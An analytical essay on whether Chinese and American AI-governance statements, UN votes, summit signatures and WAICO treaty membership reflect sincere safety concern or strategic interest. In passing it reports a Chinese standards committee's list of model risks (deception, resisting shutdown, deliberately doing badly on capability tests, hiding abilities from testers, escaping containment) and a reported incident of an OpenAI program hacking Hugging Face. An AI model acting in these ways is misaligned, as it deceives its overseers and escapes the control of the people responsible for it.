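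The other collection covers only China, and mostly what its officials and scientists have told foreigners. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to build AI far more capable than humans. MIRI argues that since at least 2017 China has consistently shown it is willing to work with other countries on governing AI, and lists about a dozen statements and actions in support.

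The 2017 date is the weakest part of MIRI's claim, because the evidence for it is a footnote citing the AI development plan that China published that year. The plan does promise to take part in global governance, but its goal was to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). The rest of the memo's evidence is about three and a half years of statements, none from before 2023.

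Those statements begin shortly after the United States imposed its first sweeping limits on chip sales to China in October 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month. A government would have started talking about AI risk at about that time whether it was alarmed by the technology or wanted to regain access to the chips.

MIRI also chose the statements because they were favourable, as the memo's title makes clear. Someone could just as easily compile a memo of discouraging signals. It might include the deleted passage on weapons, the foreign ministry's attacks on "technological monopolies", and China's absence from the governments' statement at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Neither memo would show how common each kind of statement is.

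The statements were also mostly meant for international audiences. When MIRI first issued the memo in July 2026, seven of its twelve entries quoted or described official positions, and all seven were for foreigners or international gatherings: the UN Security Council, Davos, Bletchley, a meeting with Biden, two conferences in Shanghai and the foreign ministry's texts on global governance. The other five concerned scientists and scholars, who don't speak for the government. For instance, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, which is good evidence of his own views but not of the government's.

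The consistency is only slight evidence that China is willing to cooperate. Repeating a message takes little effort, and China was behind in AI during the whole period, so it always had an interest in repeating this one. The record does rule out one cynical account, that Chinese leaders made the message up for their 2026 summits with Trump, but it can't show what they would accept in an actual agreement.

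### Chinese texts for home and for abroad

The two collections differ on loss of control. In July 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must always be able to press a stop button. The Chinese documents that Siddiqui and colleagues gathered up to April 2024 contain little about runaway machines and a lot about what chatbots are allowed to say. This difference is consistent with a government talking about loss of control mainly to impress foreigners.

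A more innocent explanation is that speeches and regulations are different kinds of text. A rule for chatbots already on sale has to deal with what they do now, while an ambassador can talk about the fate of humanity. An American ambassador's speech would probably differ from an American product standard in the same way. A fair test would compare texts of the same kind, such as a speech to foreigners and a speech to Party members.

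Two of Xi's speeches form one such pair. In April 2025 he told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response systems to keep it controllable. In July 2026 he gave an international audience in Shanghai almost exactly the same list. The main difference was that he stressed self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software to the Politburo, while in Shanghai he promised to help the Global South. However, the official media had published the Politburo speech, so Xi knew that foreigners would read it, and a strategic leader would have kept the two consistent for that reason alone.

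Other domestic texts have also moved closer to those written for foreign audiences. In July 2024, a resolution of the Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the phrase could cover risks as different as loss of control over a model and a leak of state secrets. This ambiguity tends to be lost in English translation.

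The September 2026 text is much more specific. It comes from TC260, the committee that writes China's standards for cybersecurity and AI, and MIRI added it to its memo in October. The committee writes that AI has begun to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of this "may exceed human anticipation and control". It lists disobedience and deception among the risks of models, and covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, or broke out of the environments meant to contain them.

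This is the best item in MIRI's memo. TC260 writes for Chinese companies and engineers, who gain nothing from a diplomatic gesture and may one day have to comply with what it recommends. Foreign specialists translate its texts, so the committee may also have been writing for them. But Xi's speech would have been enough for diplomats who only wanted to sound responsible. By late 2026, then, what Chinese officials said abroad about losing control of AI was much closer to what they said at home than it had been in early 2024.

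### What "human control" means

Analysts read Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control in two ways. MIRI reads it as fear that AI will escape everyone's control, which is consistent with Xi's mention in Shanghai of measures "to forestall loss of control". Chatham House says that in China the phrase means control by the Party's leading organs, such as the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Basu takes a similar view of Chinese policy as a whole, arguing from China's record on the internet that its leaders treat AI governance as a way to entrench state power. Basu adds that a Chinese company's model might censor talk of a right to protest wherever in the world people used it.

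Chatham House gives its reading in a single sentence and offers no textual evidence, but such evidence exists. China requires companies to register with the Cyberspace Administration any algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that Chinese tests of AI models focused partly on politically sensitive content.

TC260's 2026 text warns of models that hide their real abilities from the people testing them. Such a model would alarm somebody worried about losing control of AI, but it would satisfy a censor as long as it never produced a forbidden sentence. The warning therefore does not fit the idea that "human control" is only a polite name for censorship.

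The Party's desire for control is consistent with a sincere fear of AI, because a party that tries to supervise every newspaper and company has more reason than most to dislike a machine that nobody can supervise. It might fear for its own rule more than for humanity, but that fear would remain even if the United States lifted every chip restriction, so it would still be sincere in the sense used here.

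The ambiguity matters more for what an agreement would mean, because two governments can both promise to keep AI under human control without saying which humans should have that control. American and Chinese negotiators could sign the same text even if the American wanted models to obey their operators and the Chinese negotiator wanted operators to obey the Party.

### Two accounts of one agreement

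After Trump and Xi's summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments described the same agreement at almost the same time but in different words. According to the White House fact sheet, as reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the two sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or "SI", to hold an "SI Dialogue" on its risks and benefits, and to set up a channel for "SI incidents". Xinhua, China's state news agency, announced the same dialogue and channel in *Urgent* (2026), but called the technology "artificial intelligence" throughout and did not mention any agreement about the name.

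When reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about this, a spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the Americans' choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). So China neither adopted the new name nor denied having agreed to it.

Chinese officials gave their own public the same answer they gave foreigners. The Hong Kong China News Agency (香港中通社) report *中國外交部：尊重美方“超級智能”提法* (2026) says the spokesperson respected the American *tifa*, or official wording, and then gives the agreed points using the ordinary Chinese term for AI.

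The new name was Trump's own project. He had announced it at the UN that week, where later speakers kept saying "artificial", and on 29 September he signed an executive order to replace the old term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Americans now use "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. In AI safety research, "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than any human, so the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" can suggest talks about the most extreme dangers. Word counts will show a sharp rise in American mentions of superintelligence from September 2026, but that rise will not be evidence of greater official concern.

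Otherwise the two texts match closely, down to the phrase "risks and benefits" and the date of the next meeting. The accounts of what the presidents said to each other differ far more. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) compares two of them. A few hours before the talks, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also." China then published its official summary of the meeting. According to the summary, Xi said that AI must stay under human control, and Trump said that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. The White House had not published a summary by the next morning.

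Each side had attributed its own view to the other. Trump may well have said something like the words in the Chinese readout, since people are polite at summits, and nobody outside the room can check. Readouts are therefore poor evidence of what the other leader thinks, and better evidence of what the publishing government wants its readers to believe. Here, the Chinese government wanted them to believe that the United States agreed with it.

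### How American wording changed

In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which states that many risks of AI are international and "best addressed through international cooperation". The Biden administration had just ordered developers to report on their largest training runs. In 2024 it led a UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored, and the two countries agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

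Three weeks after Trump returned to office in January 2025, Vice President JD Vance said at the Paris summit, "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety." He also warned that authoritarian regimes wanted AI to control their citizens. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed "politicizing" technology and stressed the importance of AI security, according to Nukta's *China says opposes 'politicizing' technology after Vance's AI warning* (2025). A year later, in New Delhi, the American delegation mainly promoted American technology.

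By September 2026, the US government was asking other countries not to regulate AI either. *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that American officials would press G20 members not to create new oversight bodies for AI before their leaders' summit in Miami in December. *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (Geo News, 2026) described the same request at a meeting of commerce ministers in North Carolina, where Kratsios offered the other countries "Carolina Principles" to adopt.

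Three weeks after that, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He also mocked the fear of AI, saying that the people now predicting it would kill everyone had once said the same about global warming (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). But he promised that the United States would lead safely and responsibly, with the Department of Justice keeping watch (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*). When the dialogue with China followed a few days later, Kratsios wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

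In under three years, the US government went from calling for international cooperation on AI risks to asking other countries not to build institutions for it. The US led in AI throughout, so a change in its rank can't explain the reversal.

Money might explain the reversal. Reuters observed, in a report that the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS carried as *G20科技會議 美敦促各國少干預AI規範*, that the American aim at the G20 largely matched what the biggest AI companies wanted, and that nearly all of those companies are American. Safety rules that delay new models could cut their profits. But the companies wanted profits under Biden too, so their wishes explain the reversal only if Trump listens to them more than Biden did. He doesn't always listen, since several leaders of American AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown the same month and Trump turned them down.

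Party politics is a simpler explanation. Trump's coalition dislikes regulation and the UN, and a speech against "globalist" schemes pleases it whatever the subject. That would make the position partly strategic, if winning votes counts as gaining power. Trump may also sincerely think the danger is overblown. His comparison with climate change suggests that he distrusts AI warnings in the same way he has distrusted climate warnings for years.

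The wording probably exaggerates how much American policy changed. Siddiqui and colleagues list what continued from Biden to Trump, including chip controls on China, competition over technical standards and a limited willingness to talk to Beijing. They judged in 2025 that the most notable change so far was in framing, with Trump's officials avoiding the word "safety". While Trump was dismissing fears of AI in public, his Treasury secretary was proposing to the Chinese an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The US government sounded more worried in its own negotiations than in public, which suggests that some of the concern survived even where expressing it would not win public approval.

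Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that the administration, too, was divided over AI policy at home while asking the world to follow its lead.

Allies can change their wording when the United States changes its own. Days after Vance's speech in Paris, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers cited crime and national security, but Politico's headline was that Britain was dancing to Vance's tune. Britain's standing in AI had not changed that week, but annoying Washington had arguably become riskier. In September 2026, on the same day that Trump rejected global control, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for "a single set of global principles and standards". He was speaking to business leaders, who have their own reasons to prefer one set of rules.

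### What happened as China caught up

When Xi launched his governance initiative in October 2023, few outside specialists thought that any Chinese model had matched OpenAI's GPT-4, then seven months old. By August 2026, Chatham House had reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked third on the Vals Index, a league table of AI models, behind two models from Anthropic.

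The Vals Index compares models that anyone can use. American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, and American companies can buy better chips. China has become a close follower rather than the leader, so the change in its position falls short of a natural experiment.

Still, China now has less to gain from a worldwide stop, because the American lead has shrunk and a stop would also end China's chance to overtake. If slowing the Americans had been the only motive, Chinese calls for cooperation should have weakened. But Xi repeated the call in Shanghai in July 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

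That counts somewhat against the most cynical reading, but less than it first seems, because China gained new reasons to say the same thing. Chatham House argues that China's bid to lead on AI governance would win little support without impressive models, and that the models and the diplomacy now support each other. A country with a product that people want has more to gain from writing the rules for it. So a strategic government could have switched its motive from slowing the leader to setting the rules without changing its wording.

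The tone of the Chinese statements has changed more than the requests in them. In May 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson described China and the United States as "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation between the two countries, as Tian (2026) reported in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*.

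The next month, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) took a sharper tone, accusing American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and deliberately putting up barriers to cooperation. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. American sceptics explain China's calls for restraint the same way, as a sign that it is afraid of losing.

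None of this amounts to a harder position on safety. Complaints about American barriers go back at least to 2023, and proud talk about China's progress is compatible with wanting an agreement. A more telling sign is a Financial Times report, cited by Chatham House, that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models' weights. A country that is behind in AI has reason to give models away to win users, but it has more to protect as it nears the front. So far the talks are only reported. If China did restrict downloads, its promise of open access would have weakened just as its rank improved, as the strategic account predicts. That would not be conclusive, because fear of misuse is also a reason to stop publishing weights.

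### Do only followers favour restraint?

Speeches at the UN in September 2026 seemed to fit the pattern almost perfectly. The president of the leading country rejected controls, while the presidents of Brazil and Finland called for them and Emmanuel Macron of France demanded action to protect children. These three countries would lose less from restraint than the leading country would. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil called for regulation of "Big Tech", and the biggest technology companies are mostly American.

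Over a longer period, the rule has exceptions in both directions, so a country's rank may influence what its government says but doesn't determine it. The United States was ahead in 2023 and 2024, when Biden's officials supported safety cooperation and imposed reporting requirements on American developers. India is well behind, and its government prefers "innovation over restraint".

A defender of the rule could answer that Biden's policies restrained Americans very little, and that his government was tightening chip controls on China at the same time. A leading country can also favor safety standards because its own companies will find them easiest to meet. These are fair points, but they make the rule harder to test, because if a leading country's support for restraint never counts as genuine, no leading country could be an exception.

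The comparison between China and the United States is also weak because it rests on two countries, with one big change in each, and only the United States changed president. China may have been steady only because Xi has been in charge throughout. To separate the leader's effect from the country's, we would need a change of leadership in Beijing or a second American reversal under a new president.

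The evidence about AI also changed. On the eve of the UN speeches, a UN scientific panel issued a brief on the risk of losing control of AI, drawing on an incident in which an OpenAI program had gone rogue and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The panel warned of a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm. A government that followed the evidence would have grown more worried in 2026 whatever its position in the AI race, so TC260's new text could be a response to incidents like this one rather than to China's position. Trump spoke the day after the date on the brief and was as dismissive as ever. That doesn't make him insincere, since someone who already believed such warnings were a hoax would not have been persuaded by another.

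## What votes, signatures and memberships reveal

Governments' votes at the UN are easier to compare than their speeches, which can be worded to please several audiences. In a vote, every delegation responds to the same text on the same day and can only vote yes, vote no, abstain or stay away. Delegates in the minority often explain their votes. Signatures and memberships allow similar comparisons, although a government can often wait to see who else has joined.

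UN General Assembly resolutions on AI are only recommendations, and summit declarations aren't binding either. A government that supports one and then ignores it risks little beyond criticism. So although a vote is better evidence than a speech of which side a government is on, it isn't much better evidence of the government's motives.

### Agreement without a vote

The UN General Assembly adopted its main resolutions on civilian AI in 2024 and 2025 without a vote, a procedure in which silence counts as agreement. Under the World Trade Organization's formal definition, set out in South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026), members decide by consensus if nobody present formally objects. UN delegates use the term "consensus" in much the same way. Consensus therefore shows only that no government opposed a text strongly enough to object.

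A government's silence is more informative at the WTO than in the General Assembly. At the WTO, a single objection prevents consensus, and members hardly ever vote instead. In the General Assembly, an objector can only force a vote, which it will usually lose, so a government that dislikes a harmless text has little reason to object.

Consensus also hides how governments bargained over a text. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that governments held the most sensitive stage of drafting the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI in private, because the United States did not want states' positions made public. The final list of signatures doesn't show who weakened the text.

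### The two resolutions of 2024

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese-led one on capacity-building. Neither covers military uses. The American-led resolution calls on governments to develop rules and safeguards, urges companies to obey national and international law, and invites companies, researchers and campaigners to help with governance. The Chinese-led resolution calls on governments to include capacity-building in their national policies and to cooperate more on it, and it mostly asks other groups to supply technology and money. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase Chinese diplomats can use to argue against export controls.

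Each resolution suited the country that wrote it. American companies were already working on safeguards and could expect to meet any standard for trustworthy AI before their competitors. China could offer training and equipment to countries whose support it wanted, and it stood to gain from any text that made technology barriers look unfair. But each resolution also contained provisions that a sincere government would want.

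Natorski found that the first sponsors of the American resolution were mostly European and other developed countries, with a few from Africa and Asia, while those of the Chinese resolution were developing countries from Africa, Asia and the Middle East. Two "Groups of Friends" grew out of the resolutions. The United States and Morocco lead one of about 70 countries, and China and Zambia lead the other, of about 80. Natorski sees a tendency for countries to divide between North and South.

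Early sponsorship is better evidence than the adoption without a vote, since these governments chose to put their names forward. But the same pattern would appear if every government had backed the text that helped it most. Denmark doesn't need foreign training courses to use AI, and Zambia has no large developers to regulate. The split had also narrowed by the time of adoption, when the American text had more than 120 sponsors and the Chinese one more than 140. The UN has 193 members, so at least 67 must have sponsored both.

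China co-sponsored the American text, and the United States supported the Chinese text in turn. This is weak evidence that the two rivals agreed on something important, because a government that cared nothing for cooperation would probably have done the same. Neither text obliged states to do anything, and according to one legal commentary that Natorski cites, states could escape the American-led resolution by pointing to their own national strategies. Opposing either text would have failed anyway and annoyed more than a hundred countries. By joining in, each rival could also influence the other's wording.

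Still, sponsoring a rival's text goes further than staying silent. It shows that in 2024 neither government thought it had to treat UN work on AI as a contest only one side could win. Less than two years later, the American government opposed a UN step on AI, which did it little diplomatic harm.

### The vote on the scientific panel

In August 2025 the Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects, and the dialogue is a forum where governments discuss policy. The resolution passed by consensus. Denmark's representative, speaking for the EU, welcomed it as a sign that the UN was still relevant. Iraq's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had been flexible in the negotiations but had not given up its main demands.

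American diplomats could have asked for a vote on the AI text, as they did at the same meeting on a text about cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* gives the result as 114 in favour, 19 abstentions and only the United States against. Tajikistan's delegate had called that text a technical update, but the American delegate replied that it duplicated existing work and distracted the UN from its core mission of peace and security. The United States was therefore willing to oppose a text alone that morning, but not the AI text.

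In February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 people the Secretary-General had proposed for the UN's artificial intelligence panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The panel's powers had not changed since the previous August, so either the American position had hardened or its earlier silence had never meant agreement.

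The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. A rival reading is that the United States was protecting its freedom to develop AI as it liked. She gave that reading some support when she said that the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

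American diplomats had used nearly the same argument about the UN's mandate against the text on the former Soviet republics, where they had no technology to protect, so it was not an excuse invented for AI. But the argument can't fully explain the American position, because the American government also asked the G20, which is not part of the UN, to create no new oversight bodies for AI. A wish for freedom of action explains both the objection at the UN and the request to the G20.

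The panel can't regulate anyone. Its members write an annual report on existing research, so its formal powers pose little threat to anyone's freedom. But an official scientific warning makes rules harder to refuse, as the panel's September brief on losing control of AI suggested it might. American officials may have wanted to avoid such pressure, for sincere or strategic reasons. The vote does show that the administration disliked the UN's role enough to lose publicly by 117 to 2, although the political damage was modest because voting against the UN is popular with much of Trump's coalition.

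The 117 votes in favour are even harder to interpret. Formally, governments were approving a list of names for a panel that already existed, and they wanted different things from it. Britain's representative stressed independence and scientific rigour, and asked the panel's members to publish their working procedures. China's representative wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" in the panel's work. That is an unusual priority for a body set up to assess evidence, but it matches China's offer to developing countries. Of the UN's 193 members, 72 did not vote. Some delegations miss votes because they are small and busy, and the UN takes away the vote of members that owe two years' dues.

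Ukraine's abstention had little to do with AI. According to the UN's summary, the EU's speaker welcomed the panel on behalf of a group of countries that included Ukraine. Ukraine's own delegate also supported the panel, but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, citing close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Since the vote was on the whole list, Ukraine could not reject one name and accept the other 39. Scoring every abstention as half-hearted support for AI governance would therefore misrepresent Ukraine's position. It might also misrepresent Paraguay's and Tunisia's, but the summary contains no explanation from either country.

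### Paris and New Delhi

Governments decide individually whether to sign the declarations that AI summits produce, without a vote. In Paris in February 2025, more than 60 governments and organisations, including China, India, Brazil, the EU and the African Union Commission, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused.

Natorski, drawing on a news report, attributes both refusals to the words "inclusive and sustainable". That may be right about the Americans. Vice President Vance used his speech at the summit to warn against excessive regulation, and the Trump administration was attacking diversity and climate policies at home. The explanation fits Britain less well, because British officials signed a separate agreement on sustainability in Paris. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did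 not deal adequately with national security. A list of signatories therefore does not show that the Americans objected to governments promising too much regulation, while the British objected to them promising too little of substance.

The British explanation could be an excuse. A government that wanted to please Washington would be unlikely to admit it, and Britain removed "safety" from its AI institute's name within days. But Britain had organised the Bletchley summit around the most dangerous risks, which got little space in Paris, so a British official who cared about safety could also have found the text disappointing.

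In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed the final declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. The declaration was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Kratsios had just repeated at the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI, but he saw no contradiction in the American delegation signing the declaration, presumably because it imposed no rules.

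| Government statement | United States | Britain | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul (ministers), 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, 2025 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

China and the United States each signed three of the four texts. India signed all four, although its government is wary of restraints on AI. The number of signatures is therefore not a sensible measure of concern about safety, since it would rank India first and the others equal. Whether a government signed depended on the wording of each text, which the hosts chose in order to collect signatures.

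### Who joined WAICO

Membership of WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai, is a somewhat greater commitment for a government because it rests on a treaty. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) names China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, which adds up to only 28. According to The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play*, South Africa was also a founder, and no Western country signed. India did not join either.

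Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reported that eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November the official total was 38.

China's AI initiatives have drawn fewer countries as they have required more commitment. More than 140 countries sponsored its resolution in 2024, about 80 joined its Group of Friends, and 38 signed the WAICO agreement. Even if all 38 belong to the Group of Friends, more than half of that group has not signed. Some of those governments may be slow, but many evidently found it easier to make a friendly gesture towards China than to sign a treaty.

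Governments normally have to ratify a treaty after signing it. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, in a one-sentence decision that Xinhua published. Three days later, according to Xinhua, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify and that this showed its sincere wish to get the organisation going. The ratification is good evidence that China wants WAICO to exist but no evidence of why, because China proposed the organisation and hosts it, and a government that wanted only influence would have ratified just as quickly.

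### What members agree to

In the agreement, members describe WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes "beneficial, safe and fair" AI. The agreement also covers the organisation's functions, structure, decision-making and membership, according to Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a Chinese financial outlet's summary of a state television report.

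That report also lists three priorities for the organisation. The first is capacity-building through training, joint research and technical cooperation. The second is matching supply with demand, so that members can pool resources, cooperate in industry and build open-source software together. The third is support for the UN and its development goals. The priorities don't include testing dangerous models or reporting AI incidents. Although the word "safe" appears in the organisation's aims, its planned work is nearly all about access.

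The same report contains an assurance that membership would not affect a country's cooperation with others or put "unnecessary" restrictions on its AI development. Because this makes joining easier, membership is weaker evidence of a government's motives. WAICO looks shallow so far by Downs and colleagues' test of treaty depth, because it asks members to change very little.

Natorski found that Russia, Iran and Belarus consistently opposed various AI resolutions at the UN, and that Russia and Iran tried to obstruct UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, because they want each state to control AI within its borders. Yet all three have signed the WAICO agreement. Governments that guard their sovereignty so closely would probably not have joined if they had expected WAICO to restrain them, although perhaps they trust China more than UNESCO.

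Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that Article 9 regulates the organisation's finances and that members owe annual contributions to its budget. Under Article 17, they can withdraw with at least a year's written notice, but they still have to settle what they owe. The contributions are an installment cost, and how much they reveal about a government's motives depends on their size. If they are small, even a government with no interest in safety would pay them to get access to Chinese training and contracts.

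A larger cost could come from technical standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising standards and making different systems work together among WAICO's main functions. A member that adopted standards incompatible with European or American ones would give up some business with the West. No member has yet faced that choice.

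### Four readings of WAICO

Xinhua's report on the founding, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, presents WAICO as China's response to the Global South and as a step towards making AI a public good. UN Secretary-General António Guterres came to Shanghai and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. *China's WAICO Initiative*, an essay from the Turkish think tank ANKASAM, argues from the members' side that developing countries have had little say in clubs such as the G7 and the OECD, and that through WAICO they could deal with one another as well as with China, and bargain better together.

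Western commentators have mostly seen less generous motives in WAICO. The Decoder calls it China's clearest attempt yet at a parallel structure outside Western influence. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 partly agrees in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of short expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS. He thinks China doesn't need WAICO to replace other institutions, and can use it to train officials and set standards until Chinese methods, including state control of information, seem normal and members can promote them elsewhere. He is particularly worried about Serbia, a European state among the founders. Georgia, also an EU candidate, signed two weeks later.

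In the same collection, Veronika Blablová of CEIAS doubts that WAICO is mainly about rules. Blablová thinks that, on present evidence, it brings together AI projects China was already running with individual countries, and notes that Chinese leaders often announce initiatives in equally vague terms. Blablová also expects it to give China a dependable group of supporters at the UN and an outlet for its AI products. The economist Alicia García Herrero, another contributor, stresses the products, arguing that China wants open-weight models to become the world's default and that cheap models suit the Global South. But García Herrero adds that companies struggle to profit from models they give away, so this would be a costly way to pursue a purely commercial aim.

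These readings can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If WAICO is a container, its projects will be old agreements under a new name, with little new money. If it is a parallel order, members will start to prefer its standards and meetings to those of the UN. If it is a voting bloc, members' votes will move closer to China's after they join. If it is a public good, members that vote against China will get as much help as those that vote with it.

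The container reading has the best support so far, mainly because WAICO had hardly started work by November 2026. The evidence for a parallel order is mixed. No Western government joined, but some members also belong to Western-led groups, which makes them less likely to form a rival camp. Laos and Vietnam are in the group of friends of the Hiroshima Process, the G7's programme of guidelines for advanced AI, and Brazil adheres to the OECD's AI principles.

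### How to test whether members are China's allies

A researcher could check the voting-bloc reading by comparing countries that signed with countries that didn't. UN votes are public, and so are reasonable figures for trade and debt. The researcher would estimate *p*, the probability that a country signs, from four things:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁ × agreement + *b*₂ × debt + *b*₃ × trade + *b*₄ × need

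"Agreement" is how closely the country's earlier UN votes matched China's. "Debt" is what the country owes Chinese lenders, relative to its income, and "trade" is China's share of its trade. "Need" is how much it lacks computing power, electricity and trained people. The left-hand side converts a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value. Each *b* shows how strongly one factor goes with signing when the other three stay the same. All four measures should date from before July 2025, when China proposed WAICO, because countries may have changed their behaviour afterwards in the hope of benefits.

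If voting agreement with China predicted signing and need for AI access did not, WAICO would look like a group of countries friendly to China. If need predicted signing even among countries that vote alike, members probably joined for access. Either result would be better evidence of the members' motives than of China's, although it would also reflect which countries China courted.

The two factors are hard to separate. Poor countries tend to vote with China at the UN anyway, because both favour resolutions on development and sovereignty. A high agreement score may therefore reflect only shared interests, not deference. Running the same comparison for an older Chinese initiative, such as the Belt and Road, would help. If the same countries joined both for the same apparent reasons, WAICO's membership has little to do with AI.

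Twenty-nine signatories are also very few for this purpose. In an invented example that leaves out China, 20 of the 96 countries that voted most like it signed, and 8 of the 96 that voted least like it. The rates would be 21% and 8%, a gap of about 12 points, but with the usual margin of error, the true gap could be anywhere from 3 to 22 points. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten signatories for each factor in the equation. The 28 signatories other than China would therefore support two factors, or three if the rule is applied loosely, and the equation has four. Using the later total of 38 helps only a little.

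Even these numbers overstate the evidence, because the signatories did not decide independently. The original 29 include Russia and five other former Soviet republics with close ties to it. If Russia's decision influenced the others, the six signatures provide less evidence than six independent decisions would.

A better test, which will become possible with time, is to compare how members' UN votes change after they join WAICO with how the votes of similar countries outside it change. If members went from agreeing with China in 80% of votes to 86%, while the other countries went from 78% to 82%, joining would account for at most about 2 points of the members' 6-point rise. Most of those votes would concern other subjects, though, because the General Assembly rarely votes on AI.

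## What governments accept at home while they advise others

A government's domestic rules on AI are a better guide to its motives than its votes at the UN, because it can vote for safe AI without changing anything in its own laboratories. It gives up more when it makes its own developers, agencies and armed forces follow the advice it gives other countries, since restraint can slow growth and anger powerful companies. A government that only wanted a reputation for caution would try to avoid those consequences.

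### Which costs count

Governments bear some of the costs of restraint themselves when they fund testing institutes or forbid their own agencies to use a system that would save money. Funding a testing institute is fairly weak evidence that a government is concerned about safety, because a government seeking strategic advantage might want one too.

Companies bear other burdens, such as testing a model for months before selling it. Their government then loses economic growth and tax revenue, and the country may fall behind a rival, which a strategic government would particularly want to avoid. A government loses much less if the companies are foreign.

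Some expensive rules have purposes other than safety. A government that censors newspapers would make companies filter their chatbots' political answers even if AI posed no danger, so the cost of that filtering isn't evidence that officials fear losing control of AI.

Comparing a government's advice with its domestic policy also favors governments that recommend very little. A government that advises others not to regulate AI and does not regulate it at home is consistent, but it may still be careless.

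### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, presented it as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had set up. MIRI counts it among the promising signals from China.

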